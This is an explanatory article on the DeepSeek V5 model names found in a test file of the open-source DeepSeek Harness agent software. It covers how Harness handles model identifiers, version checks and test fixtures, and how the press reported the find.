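# The DeepSeek V5 model names found in the DeepSeek Harness repository in October 2026

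## DeepSeek's models and the Harness software

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company from Hangzhou that builds large language models and publishes their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. In September 2026 it was starting to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *Chinas DeepSeek launches V41 Flash model*, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) put its latest fundraising round at about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). Its current models belong to a fourth generation, V4. In late October 2026 developers noticed three names that point to a fifth, `deepseek-v5`, `deepseek-v5-open` and `deepseek-v5-next`, in the public source code of DeepSeek Harness, the company's program for running AI agents. DeepSeek had announced no such model. The strength of this evidence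 depends a good deal on how programs like Harness handle model names.

### The 2026 releases

People use DeepSeek's models through its app and website, or through its API, which lets other programs send requests to the models for a fee. Each API request must include a model identifier, a short text string that specifies which model to use. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the identifier and date of each release.

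| Date in 2026 | Release | Model identifier | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 preview, in two sizes | `deepseek-v4-pro`, `deepseek-v4-flash` | First models of the V4 generation |
| 31 July | Official V4-Flash | `deepseek-v4-flash` | Further training, same architecture |
| 13 August | Official V4-Pro | `deepseek-v4-pro` | Much better results on agent tasks |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | `deepseek-flash` | New architecture, image input |
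| 17 October | V4.1-Flash-1017 | `deepseek-flash` | New weights, same architecture |

The two April models differ mainly in size. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (learned numbers), with 49 billion active at a time, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active (DeepSeek, 2026). Both were previews. The official V4-Flash followed fourteen weeks later and the official V4-Pro two weeks after that, both with unchanged architectures. For V4-Flash, the company also kept the size the same and redid only the post-training, the later phase of training that shapes how a model responds and uses tools. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that this made it outperform the larger V4-Pro preview on independent tests.

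V4.1-Flash was a bigger technical change. It has 552 billion parameters and a new design that activates 8 billion of them for input and 16 billion for output (DeepSeek, 2026). The October update changed only the weights, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. DeepSeek also released an experimental V4-Flash with vision on 21 August, which V4.1-Flash replaced within three weeks. The newest entry in the change log, dated 13 November, makes web search, file input and similar functions available to developers but introduces no new model. V5 does not appear in the log.

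### What a harness does

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. An agent harness is software that does these things for the model.

One of the jobs in Starry Hope's beginner's guide, *DeepSeek Harness Coding Agent on Omarchy* (2026), is to build a small web page that shows a clock. Harness sends the user's request to a DeepSeek model, which replies with an instruction to create a file. Harness creates the file on the user's computer, records the step and sends the result back to the model. The model then replies with either another instruction or a message that the page is ready. Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) describes the same loop, in which the model interprets the request and indicates an action, and Harness organises the execution.

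The model and the harness are separate pieces of software that can change independently, and each separately affects results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of multistep tasks in a command-line environment, the official V4-Pro scored 87.9 percent in DeepSeek's own tests with Harness. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, also from DeepLearning.AI, compares that figure with two independent evaluations in which the same model scored 78.7 and 54.7 percent in other harnesses. Harness does not depend on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek built it from plugins, and the model is one of the parts a developer can swap.

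On 13 August, the day it released the official V4-Pro, DeepSeek also released version 0.1 of Harness as a developer preview and published its source code under the MIT License, Global Times reported. The licence lets anyone use, change, share or sell the software if they keep the copyright and licence notices. Because the code is public, outsiders could read the parts where the V5 names appear.

TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, reported version 0.1.5 of Harness on 10 September, with adaptations for V4.1-Flash. The 0.2 preview followed on 29 September with desktop apps for macOS and Windows, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness 桌面端预览版 v0.2 发布，支持插件安装与自动化任务*. On 17 October DeepSeek recommended version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later for its updated Flash model. Software compares version numbers from left to right, so 0.2.1 is newer than 0.1.5, and 1.0.0 would be newer than both.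 A suffix such as "alpha" or "rc" (release candidate) marks a trial build released before the finished version with the same number.

Some people run older versions of Harness. On 16 November the latest preview on GitHub, the website where DeepSeek publishes the code, was 0.2.2-rc.3, while Omarchy, a Linux system that offers Harness as one of its default agents, was still installing 0.2.2-rc.1. Since 1.54 million people used Harness through DeepSeek's own service on a single day in early November, a great many copies must be out of date. This is a problem when a new model needs a feature that older copies lack. Version 0.1.5, for example, made it possible to update the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, without discarding the stored work on the conversation so far. Older copies can't do this with any model.

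### How Harness refers to a model

Making the clock page involves at least two computers. Harness, the client, runs on the user's machine. The model is far too large for that machine, so it runs on DeepSeek's servers. Each request from the client to the server includes a model identifier, in this case `deepseek-flash`.

Users never have to see that string. In the Starry Hope guide, the Harness menu shows "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash High", where "High" is how much the model reasons before it answers. DeepSeek's *Lists Models* reference page shows how the label and identifier are linked. It describes requests to `/models`, which return a list with one entry for each available model. The sample entry for the Flash model has the identifier `deepseek-flash` and the display name "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash". It also gives the types of input the model accepts (text and images), the most text it can handle at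 once (1,048,576 tokens, or word fragments) and the available levels of reasoning effort, with "high" as the default. The entry for `deepseek-v4-pro` differs in a few places. That model accepts only text, and it takes a system prompt only at the start of a conversation.

When a user signs in with a DeepSeek account, Harness requests the model list and uses it to determine which models the user can select and which require a newer version of Harness, according to *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). Each version of Harness also ships with a built-in catalogue of models, so it can look up an identifier either in the list from the server or in the catalogue, which was current when DeepSeek built that version.

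### Why an identifier is only a string

`deepseek-flash` works more like a reassignable label than the name of a specific model. The model it refers to can change, and the label can exist without a model assigned to it.

DeepSeek has changed the models behind its API names while keeping the names the same. Between April and August, the model served as `deepseek-v4-pro` improved from 72.1 to 87.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in DeepSeek's tests. The name `deepseek-v4-flash` led to the preview in April and to the official V4-Flash from 31 July. On 10 September DeepSeek retired that model and, for compatibility, temporarily routed requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1-Flash. Programs using the old name kept working that day, but they reached a model with a different architecture.

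Several strings can also lead to one model. From April until their retirement in July, the older identifiers `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` both led to V4-Flash, the first with step-by-step reasoning switched off and the second with it switched on. DeepSeek makes these assignments on its server and can change them at will, without anyone having to edit the identifiers in their programs. When it launched V4.1-Flash, it planned to send all requests for `deepseek-v4-pro` to the new model from 14 September, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. After users objected, DeepSeek kept V4-Pro in service.

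A model name with no model behind it is just as ordinary. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, used to offer DeepSeek's older R1 model but dropped it because few people used it. Some users still had `deepseek-r1` in their settings, and they could only find out that it no longer worked by sending the name to Cursor's server, which returned the error "Model name is not valid". In the forum thread *ALL! DeepSeek models as being forcibly prevented from running on Cursor*, someone advised them to delete the entry.

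Like the corresponding DeepSeek page, *Models* in OpenAI's API reference defines the identifier as a string that a program can use in its requests. A developer can type such a string into a file even if the model does not exist. The server alone determines whether a request with that string gets an answer.

### Repositories, tests and invented names

DeepSeek keeps the source code of Harness in a public GitHub repository, a folder of files stored with the history of every change to them. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes its author, its date and the exact lines added or removed, so anyone can look up when a particular line was added and under whose name. One copy of the repository has 12,293 commits. On the repository's front page, DeepSeek warns in capital letters of changes that will break compatibility, which suggests that the software is changing quickly.

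Much of the code in a repository like this consists of automated tests, which users have no reason to run. Each test is a small program that runs one part of the main program on a chosen input and checks whether the result matches what the engineer expects. Engineers rerun the tests after each change to catch fixes that break something else.

An engineer might want to check that the menu from which the clock-page user picked V4.1-Flash leaves out any model that needs a newer version of Harness. The real model list is little help because on most days it may contain no such model, and it can change overnight. So the engineer writes a made-up list of two models into the test. The first, `deepseek-flash`, works with every version of Harness. The second, `clock-model-9`, has a minimum client version (the oldest version of Harness that may use it) well above the current one. The test runs the menu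 code on this list and passes if the menu includes `deepseek-flash` and leaves out `clock-model-9`.

Invented input of this sort is a test fixture. The test works even though `clock-model-9` has no weights and no server has ever received a request for it, and an arbitrary word would work just as well. A fixture can also mix real and invented names, as this one does, and the code under test treats both alike. The test's result therefore doesn't show which of the names belongs to an actual model.

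`clock-model-9` is a placeholder as well. Programmers use the word both for things they intend to supply later and for things nobody plans to make, so the term leaves open whether anything will ever replace the name. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) traced the three V5 names to code of this type, in tests of how Harness handles model compatibility.

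## Where the three names were found and who added them

All three names are in a single test file, `packages/llm/llm-deepseek-account/tests/provider.spec.ts`, which TechNode linked to. The packages under `llm` (large language model) connect Harness to models, and `llm-deepseek-account` does so for people who sign in with a DeepSeek account. "Spec" is a common label for a test file, and "ts" stands for TypeScript, the programming language Harness is written in.

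In the clock-page example, this package requests the model list when the user signs in. Developers can also connect with an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer, through a separate adapter in Harness. The tests in `provider.spec.ts` cover only account sign-in.

IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, found the names near line 154, beside `deepseek-v4-pro`. TechNode found `deepseek-v5-open` next to DeepSeek Flash in one of the tests. The file therefore mixes the V5 names with names of models already in use. No outlet reported a V5 name in the list that DeepSeek's server sends. The built-in catalogue doesn't contain `deepseek-v5` either, according to the 凤凰网 article from the Chinese media account Zimubang (字母榜). Someone who signed in to Harness in late October would have found no V5 in the menu.

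### The dates

Zimubang reported that a contributor named Jiang Yichen (蒋奕晨) uploaded the three names on 24 September 2026. A developer, whom IT之家 did not name, noticed them on the evening of 27 October. The first articles appeared on 28 October, and TechNode published its article on 29 October.

By these dates, the names had been public for 33 days before anyone drew attention to them in October. The upload date matters because people tend to connect a find with whatever else is happening that week. Jiang uploaded the names two weeks after the release of V4.1-Flash and five days before the 0.2 preview of Harness. They were already in the repository when DeepSeek released another Flash update on 17 October. If some event inside the company prompted Jiang to write "v5", it happened in September or earlier.

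Within three days of DeepSeek creating the repository, 124,089 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, it. But people who star a popular program seldom read its tests, and a few lines of test input are easy to miss among thousands of commits.

### How to check the commit

Only Zimubang gave the date and the author, so both rest on one article. Anyone can check them in the repository's history.

DeepSeek's own page for Harness directs developers to `deepseek-harness` under the GitHub account `deepseek-ai`. The account name matters because any GitHub user can copy the repository, change a line and publish the result with the same front page as the original. There were 12,288 copies by 16 August. The program's name is not enough to identify the software either, since the public library of Python packages has a different `deepseek-harness`, which is a client for the V4 models. A screenshot of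 the V5 lines that leaves out the account name is therefore poor evidence.

The "History" button on the test file's page lists the commits that changed the file. The 24 September commit should show the V5 lines with a plus sign in front of each, which marks an added line. GitHub's "Blame" view, which shows the most recent commit to change each line, is quicker to use but can mislead. If an engineer re-indented the V5 lines in October, "Blame" would show the October date and that engineer's name.

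A more thorough method is to download the repository with its history and run `git log -S "deepseek-v5" --reverse`. Git, the program that records the history, then lists the commits that changed how many times the string occurs in a file, oldest first. The first result is normally the commit that introduced the name. The search covers all files, so it would also find a V5 name elsewhere in the code, or a later commit that deleted one. TechNode's link opens the newest version of the file, where line 154 may have changed by now, but the history keeps the older version.

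Even then, the date the names became public would be uncertain. A commit's date normally comes from the clock of the computer where the engineer made it. The commit can stay on that computer, or in a company's private copy of the code, before it reaches the public repository. Zimubang described 24 September as the upload date. If it took that date from the commit, the names may have become public somewhat later, and 33 days is the longest they can have been there. GitHub's "Activity" page records when commits arrived, so it would show when the names became public.

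### What the repository and the author prove

If the repository's history matches Zimubang's account, the names are not a hoax. Outsiders can propose changes to a public repository, but only people with the owner's permission can add them, so someone with DeepSeek's permission either wrote the V5 lines or accepted them.

This shows who can edit the software, but it doesn't show that the company has decided to build or sell a model called V5. Engineers choose test input many times a day, and management is unlikely to approve each invented name. A model card (the document that describes a released model) or a change log entry would be better evidence, because the company publishes those to inform its customers.

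Zimubang described Jiang as a graduate of Tsinghua University and one of the core contributors to Harness, citing the repository's GitHub page. Only Cui Tianyi (崔添翼) had made more commits than Jiang in the project's early period. Jiang had worked on adapting Harness to different models, on its web interface and on restoring lost connections, among other things.

Testing the model list is a routine task for someone with that record. A person who adapts Harness to new models may hear about the next one early, but it is just as possible that Jiang needed a model name that Harness did not recognize and created it by adding one to the current generation's number. The author's name on the commit does not show which happened, and Zimubang's article contains no comment from Jiang.

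### How the press reported the find

The reports agree on the three names and the repository, partly because some reports copied others. They differ in how much importance they attach to the names.

快科技 published *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026) at 13:18 Beijing time on 28 October. The headline means roughly "The next wave really is a big one: the DeepSeek V5 model has already shown up in the official code base". This is wrong, because the repository holds client software that contains only the names, not a model. The article was more careful and conceded that the code did not show a release was close, but it still guessed November. It also dated the release of V4.1-Flash to 17 September, a week too late.

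快科技 asked DeepSeek's own chatbot, nicknamed "the big fat fish", to explain the code. The chatbot replied that the mechanism for new models was ready and that the V5 entries were placeholders for now. This reply is a language model's interpretation of the code, not a comment from DeepSeek, and there is no reason to think that the chatbot knows the company's plans.

快科技 also reported that users had noticed changed model "fingerprints" on the evening of 27 October and had guessed that a new model was coming soon. It did not explain the term. The users probably meant the system fingerprint, a short code that DeepSeek's API returns with an answer to identify the configuration that produced it. The code may change because of a new model or because DeepSeek changed something else on its servers. The fingerprints are therefore evidence about the server, while the test file belongs to the client.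 If Zimubang's date is right, the V5 lines had been in that file for a month by then. People noticed both on the same evening because that is when they were looking, and perhaps the first discovery prompted them to search for more.

IT之家 published the most cautious of the Chinese reports. It described the entries as placeholders in the framework rather than models that anyone could call, and warned that a placeholder does not mean a release is near. Its account of the mechanism closely matches the chatbot's answer in 快科技, including the claim that DeepSeek could switch V5 on by editing the model list without a new version of Harness. The two outlets may have drawn on the same post or the same chatbot, so they should not count as two independent readings of the code.

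Zimubang's article appeared on 凤凰网 at 17:37. In the headline, Zimubang called the test file a "leak", in quotation marks, and asked whether V5 was about to arrive. The quotation marks were appropriate because DeepSeek had published the file itself. Zimubang did the most original reporting of the group, giving the commit's date and author, and drew the strongest conclusion, that V5 was either in training or on the schedule. It mentioned but rejected the objection that the names were fake data.

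DoNews carried the same text at 18:30, and TMTPost carried it at 20:19. Both added a summary line saying the names might be placeholders, so some readers saw the article with that caveat and others saw it presented as a leak. The sites that come up in a search for Jiang's name all carry this one article, though a reader may think several newsrooms confirmed it. 凤凰网 did not vouch for this article or for 快科技's. Both articles came through its platform for user uploads, and a notice under each limits the portal's role to storing the content.

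TechNode's English report on 29 October is the shortest and plainest. It described the tests, linked to the file and noted that the entries contain no specifications, benchmark results or release schedule. However, it left out the date of the commit and wrote that the names had "appeared", which makes them sound new. It also called the code an early look at V5 naming. Even this report assumed that the strings are names for a real V5, which the test file alone cannot establish.

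### DeepSeek's silence

DeepSeek had not explained the entries by 28 October, according to IT之家, and it had published no announcement, model card or API identifier for a V5 series. The Harness team, which is responsible for the repository, introduced a prototype coding agent called Super-agent in a WeChat post on 31 October, but Bloomberg's report on the post does not mention V5. DeepSeek also released usage figures for Harness as of 4 November, with no reported comment on the names.

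The next large announcement came on 1 December, when DeepSeek published the code of DeepInfer, the software that runs its models on its servers, in a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that this release supports V4.1-Flash. The closest thing to a hint about V5 is in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, a Taiwanese report on the same release, which says DeepSeek hopes more powerful intelligence will reach more organisations and people in the near future. DeepSeek named no model, and the statement is general enough that a company could make it at any time.

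On 3 November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily (科创板日报) reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The newspaper attributed this to several unnamed people in the industry's supply chain, not to DeepSeek, according to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) covered the story in English a day later. The report concerns hardware and does not explain the test file or the model names.

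DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence. The company would have good reason not to discuss V5 before launch if it were preparing the model, but it might also see no need to correct news articles about a line of test input if Jiang had made the names up. 세계일보's *딥시크, 돌풍 1년 만에 새 AI모델 정황…미중 기술 경쟁 가속* (2026) reported that DeepSeek also gave no explanation in January 2026, when developers found another unknown identifier, `MODEL1`, in code that it had published on GitHub.

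## What the test does with each name

In the test, Harness hides `deepseek-v5`, shows `deepseek-v5-open` and requires a newer version of itself for `deepseek-v5-next`. DeepSeek has not explained the names, but three outlets have published consistent accounts of the code around them. Zimubang's article on 凤凰网 describes the code most fully, IT之家 quoted two short pieces of it, and TechNode described what the tests check.

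### From sign-in to the menu

When the user who wants a clock page signs in with a DeepSeek account, Harness goes through roughly these steps:

1. Harness sends a request to `/models` and receives the model list.
2. For each entry in the list, it checks whether there is a minimum client version.
3. If there is one, Harness compares it with its own version number. If Harness is new enough, the model appears in the menu. If Harness is too old, the user has to upgrade before using the model.
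4. If there is no minimum, Harness looks for the identifier in its built-in catalogue. It shows the models it finds there and hides the rest.

This order is a reconstruction from the outcomes that Zimubang reported. DeepSeek's engineers may have arranged the checks differently and still gotten the same outcomes.

The reason for hiding a model that the server offers is that models differ in how a client has to treat them, and a client that gets this wrong can fail without any error message. In one of the API's formats, for example, `deepseek-flash` follows a new system prompt in mid-conversation, while `deepseek-v4-pro` takes one only at the start. If the user changed the standing instructions halfway through the clock job, a client that treated Pro like Flash would add the new instructions to the end of the conversation, and Pro would keep following the old ones.

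The test runs Harness through the same steps, but nobody signs in and the list is invented. A test for a different DeepSeek client, published on the code-hosting site GitCode, shows a common way to do this. It replaces the function that fetches data from the internet with one that always returns the same list, containing `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner`. The client then processes this list as if it had come from DeepSeek. The Harness test presumably works similarly.

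### The three cases

| Identifier | Minimum client version | What Harness does |
|---|---|---|
| `deepseek-v5` | None | Finds no such model in its catalogue, hides it, and returns `MODEL_UNSUPPORTED` if someone calls it |
| `deepseek-v5-open` | 0.0.1 | Shows it |
| `deepseek-v5-next` | 99.0.0-alpha.1 | Demands an upgrade |

The entry for `deepseek-v5` contains the least information. It has no minimum version, so Harness can only check its catalogue, which doesn't contain the name. Harness therefore leaves the model out of the menu and returns the error `MODEL_UNSUPPORTED` for any attempt to use it.

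Harness needs the error as well as the missing menu entry because people can choose a model without opening the menu. Opper, a service that offers models from several companies through one API, documents how to set Harness's default model by hand in `settings.yaml`, which is useful for jobs that run without the Harness web page. A user who had read the news in October could have typed `deepseek-v5` into that file. The error probably comes from Harness itself, because the name is missing from its own catalogue. In the Cursor case, by contrast, the editor sent the outdated `deepseek-r1` to a server, which rejected it.

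`deepseek-v5-open` is just as new to Harness, but it appears in the menu because of a condition in the code, `requires('0.0.1')`, which IT之家 quoted. The first public version of Harness was 0.1, so every public version meets this minimum. If the code set no minimum, Harness would fall back on its catalogue and hide the model. Since the minimum is set and met, Harness instead relies on the server's information that the model will work, and shows it.

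TechNode reported that one test allows this entry to appear alongside DeepSeek Flash. An engineer can therefore use it to check that Harness both adds an unfamiliar model and keeps the familiar one.

The minimum version for `deepseek-v5-next` is `requires('99.0.0-alpha.1')`, far above any existing version, so Harness requires an upgrade. The reports don't describe what the user would see, which might be a greyed-out menu entry or a message after the user selects the model.

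The endings of the names match these outcomes. Zimubang took "open" to mean open to all users, which fits an entry that any version of Harness may use. "Next" fits a model that needs the next version of the client. The test doesn't deal with weights or licences, so it doesn't show whether `deepseek-v5-open` has downloadable weights, as people who follow DeepSeek might assume from the name.

The reported cases do not cover every combination. For instance, DeepSeek might later set a minimum version for `deepseek-flash`, which is already in the catalogue. Under the order of steps above, an old copy of Harness would require an upgrade for a model it had been using for months. If the code instead checks the catalogue first, the old copy would keep showing the model.

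### How programs compare versions

The results for `deepseek-v5-open` and `deepseek-v5-next` depend on comparing two version numbers. Most JavaScript and TypeScript software follows Semantic Versioning, which compares the three parts of each version number from left to right and stops at the first difference.

DeepSeek recommended version 0.2.1-rc.1 for its October model. To compare it with 0.0.1, a program starts with the first numbers, which are both 0. The second numbers are 2 and 0, so 0.2.1-rc.1 is newer, and the program ignores the rest. To compare it with 99.0.0-alpha.1, the program needs only the first numbers, because 0 is less than 99.

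The results were the same when the V5 names entered the repository. On 25 September, the day after the reported upload, DeepSeek had a desktop preview online numbered 0.1.7-rc.2, which also lies between 0.0.1 and 99.0.0-alpha.1.

Suffixes matter only when all three numbers are equal. Versions with a suffix, called pre-releases, sort alphabetically by the word in the suffix and then by the number after it. From oldest to newest, a series might be:

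0.2.1-alpha.1, 0.2.1-rc.1, 0.2.1-rc.3, 0.2.1, 0.2.2-rc.1

The last one is a trial build but still newer than the finished 0.2.1, because its third number is higher.

These small differences can affect users. Suppose DeepSeek had released a model that required Harness 0.2.2-rc.3 or later in mid-November, when Omarchy was still installing 0.2.2-rc.1. Omarchy users would have been told they had to upgrade, but Omarchy's normal way of installing Harness would have given them rc.1 again. They would have had to get the newer build another way or wait.

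People who build Harness from source could keep seeing a demand to upgrade even after downloading the new code. DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for other developers, points out that the command for starting such a copy does not rebuild it, so someone who forgot to rebuild would still be running the old program.

### The pre-release trap

A program can check whether a version is new enough by comparing it directly with another version, as above, or by testing whether it falls within a range such as "0.0.1 or later". The two methods can give opposite results for pre-releases.

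The `semver` library, which the JavaScript package manager npm uses, has functions for both. By default, its range check rejects a pre-release unless the range itself includes a pre-release with the same three numbers. This rule suits an automatic installer, because a developer who asks for "version 0.0.1 or later" of a component usually wants a finished version and not a trial build, but it is a poor fit for a program that is checking how old its own version is.

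| Installed version | Minimum | Direct comparison | Default range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2.1 | 0.0.1 | New enough | Accepts |
| 0.2.1-rc.1 | 0.0.1 | New enough | Rejects |
| 0.2.2-rc.1 | 0.2.1-rc.1 | New enough | Rejects |
| 0.2.1-rc.1 | 99.0.0-alpha.1 | Too old | Rejects |

The default range check would require a user of 0.2.1-rc.1 to upgrade for `deepseek-v5-open`, although that model's minimum version is meant to allow everyone. Even a user of 0.2.2-rc.1, a newer build than the minimum, would have to upgrade. DeepSeek distributes many Harness versions as release candidates, so this mistake would affect a large share of users. Developers can avoid it by comparing versions directly or by enabling an option that includes pre-releases.

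The two calls that IT之家 quoted contain the minimum versions but not the comparison, so they do not show which method Harness uses. `deepseek-v5-next` could not reveal the method either, since both methods reject it. `deepseek-v5-open` could if the test runs with a release candidate as the client's version, because only a direct comparison or a range check that includes pre-releases would then show the model. This is a practical reason to have a test with such a low minimum.

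### Why the test uses version 99

To test the upgrade requirement, an engineer needs a minimum version that Harness does not meet. In late September, 0.3.0 would have worked, but only until Harness reached that version, and DeepSeek had taken just 47 days to get from 0.1 to the 0.2 preview. From 0.3.0 on, Harness would show the model instead of requiring an upgrade, and the test would fail even though the code was correct. Someone would then have to find out why and raise the number.

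Harness will practically never reach version 99.0.0. Even if DeepSeek raised the first number every month, it would need more than eight years to get there. Zimubang also concluded that Harness will never reach it and that the author wrote the number to trigger the upgrade demand reliably. The entry for `deepseek-v5-open` uses 0.0.1. Harness will always be newer than that, so this result will not change with the next release either.

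An engineer can also keep such a test stable by giving Harness a fixed, fake version number during the test and using ordinary numbers for the minimums. The choice of 99 suggests that this test uses the program's real version number, though engineers also pick extreme values out of habit or to make a test's purpose obvious to colleagues.

The number would be high even without the suffix "alpha.1", which may be there because real minimums can have suffixes. For the October model, DeepSeek advised upgrading to "0.2.1-rc.1 or later", and a model entry with that requirement would need a suffix in its minimum. A test with a suffix in the minimum checks that Harness can read one.

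Requiring 99.0.0-alpha.1 would make no sense in a real model list because it would lock out every user. The author therefore invented at least this part of the entry, wherever the name `deepseek-v5-next` came from.

### The public model list

DeepSeek documents the answer to a `/models` request for developers who use its API. The sample answer lists two models, with the following fields.

| Field | Content | `deepseek-flash` | `deepseek-v4-pro` |
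|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | Model identifier | `deepseek-flash` | `deepseek-v4-pro` |
| `object` | Type of entry | model | model |
| `owned_by` | Owner of the model | deepseek | deepseek |
| `name` | Display name | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| `context_window` | Most tokens for input and output together | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| `max_output_tokens` | Most tokens in one answer | 393,216 | 393,216 |
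| `input_modalities` | Accepted input | text, image | text |
| `output_modalities` | Possible output | text | text |
| `effort` | Levels of reasoning effort | low, high, max (default: high) | low, high, max (default: high) |
| `api_capabilities` | Handling of a changed system prompt | anywhere in the conversation | only at the start |

Neither the sample nor the description of the fields includes a minimum client version, which two of the three cases in the test depend on. If DeepSeek's server sent Harness exactly this public list, Harness could not reach the test's outcome for `deepseek-v5-open` or `deepseek-v5-next`.

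One possible explanation is that Harness receives a different list. The V5 names are in the tests for account sign-in, while the public reference is for developers with an API key, and DeepSeek could send each a different list. A minimum Harness version would be of no use to most API customers, so DeepSeek has little reason to include it in theirs.

DeepSeek might also send the field without documenting it on the public page. A separate file in the repository already documents "wire extensions", which are additions to the data that Harness and the API exchange. *DeepSeek Harness Keeps Uploading Your Sessions After You Turn Telemetry Off* (2026), a blog post on the program's data collection, quotes a passage from that file about a log of the user's session that Harness sends to DeepSeek. The public reference therefore isn't a complete guide to the traffic between Harness and the server, but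 the quoted passage does not mention minimum versions.

The field may also not be in use yet. Engineers often write and test the client's side of a feature before the server's side is ready, and an invented list lets them do that. A developer could find out by signing in to Harness with an account and inspecting the server's response. A request with an API key would be easier, but it might return only the public list.

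The test on GitCode has just `id`, `object` and `owned_by` for each model, far fewer fields than the current reference. Many programs skip fields they don't recognise, so DeepSeek can usually add one without breaking them. A missing field can cause more trouble. docs.rs' *defect-llm 0.1.0-alpha.6* explains that this Rust library, which connects an agent called defect to various models, needed separate code for DeepSeek's list because the list lacks the `created` field that OpenAI's format requires. The library could reuse its OpenAI code for everything else.

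### Could DeepSeek add a model without updating Harness?

IT之家, 快科技 and Zimubang wrote that DeepSeek could make V5 available by editing the model list on its server, without a new version of Harness. The test supports this claim for an entry like `deepseek-v5-open`, because Harness shows a model that is not in its catalogue, using only what the list contains. The claim has limits that the reports mostly left out.

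A copy of Harness can apply the minimum-version rule only if its code includes the rule. IT之家 wrote that older clients could keep working after the switch because a minimum of 0.0.1 is so low, and Zimubang wrote that any version could use the model. They are right numerically, since even the first release from August is newer than 0.0.1. But if DeepSeek added the rule in September, the August copy has no code to read the requirement and would treat the model as it already treated unfamiliar ones. It is unclear from the reports which version first included the rule.

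The new model must also work with Harness's existing features. The public list helps because it describes the model in a form that a program can use. If a V5 model offered only "low" and "high" effort, a suitably written client could read those levels from the list and show them in its menu. The list cannot add features to the client, though. If a model accepted audio, the server could add "audio" to its input types, but the client would still need a button for recording or uploading sound and code to send the file in the right format.

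V4.1-Flash is an example of the difference. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026), the version released with the model let users upload images and PDFs, and it supported V4.1-Flash in three ways of working, including one in which the model writes a program to call several tools. A new line in the model list could have marked V4.1-Flash as accepting images, but it could not have added the upload feature to older copies of Harness.

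Some models would be of little use in Harness even if its menu listed them. In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale for two weeks through a temporary server address, without support for tool calls, which an agent harness relies on to create files and run commands. If Harness had existed then, its menu could have listed Speciale, but the model could not have built the clock page in the normal way.

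Even if DeepSeek added a working V5 entry to the model menu, users would have to select it unless the company also changed the default. Starry Hope's guide lists V4.1-Flash as the default and Pro as another choice in the menu.

DeepSeek can launch a model from the server more easily by putting it behind an existing identifier, as it did with `deepseek-flash` on 17 October. That update shows that a new model does not always require a new client release at the same time. Zimubang wrote that new models used to require one, which can be true of a model with a new identifier.

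Neither route requires the V5 names in the test file. Harness can show an unfamiliar model without anyone first adding its name to the program. DeepSeek could still launch a `deepseek-v5` in the same way if it deleted all three names from the test, and keeping them does not make a launch any easier. A launch would need a finished model, enough computers to run it and a suitable entry in the real model list. All of these are on DeepSeek's side, outside the public repository.

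The mechanism may also change before any V5 arrives, since DeepSeek still classes Harness as a developer preview.

### Could all other software switch at once?

Zimubang also claimed that other software that can call DeepSeek's models could switch to V5 instantly, without an update. Its evidence is a note in the repository's change history that the adapter for API keys now updates its model list in the same way as account sign-in. This change extends the mechanism to more people, but the adapter is part of Harness, so the note doesn't apply to programs that other companies write.

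Even within Harness, how a model list is updated depends on the provider. Users who connect it to Opper have to click "Fetch available models", select the ones they want and save. A model that Opper added later would not appear until they did this again.

Users of Docker's agent software write the model name into a configuration file. The example in *DeepSeek*, Docker's documentation for connecting the software to DeepSeek, uses `deepseek-chat`, which DeepSeek retired in July. A user with that line would have to change it to reach a model called `deepseek-v5`, regardless of which models DeepSeek's server listed.

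LlamaIndex's *DEEPSEEK_MODELS* documents a fixed list of two models inside a programming library, `deepseek-coder` and `deepseek-chat`, each with a limit of 128,000 tokens. An update on DeepSeek's server does not change this list. The library's developers would have to publish a version that includes the new model, and programmers who use the library would then have to install it.

DeepSeek's instructions for other tools work similarly. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) describes the company's guide to using V4 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code normally chooses between several Claude models, and the guide assigns a DeepSeek model to each through settings on the user's computer. V4-Pro replaces Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and V4-Flash handles smaller tasks that the main agent delegates. A user who wanted V5 for the main work would have to edit these settings.

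Programs that do request DeepSeek's model list, such as the library for the defect agent, come closest to Zimubang's claim. They could find a new identifier on the day it appeared, but they have no reason to handle a minimum version of Harness. If DeepSeek put an entry like `deepseek-v5-next` on the public list, such a program might offer the model to its users while Harness still required an upgrade. Whether the model worked would depend on the program's features.

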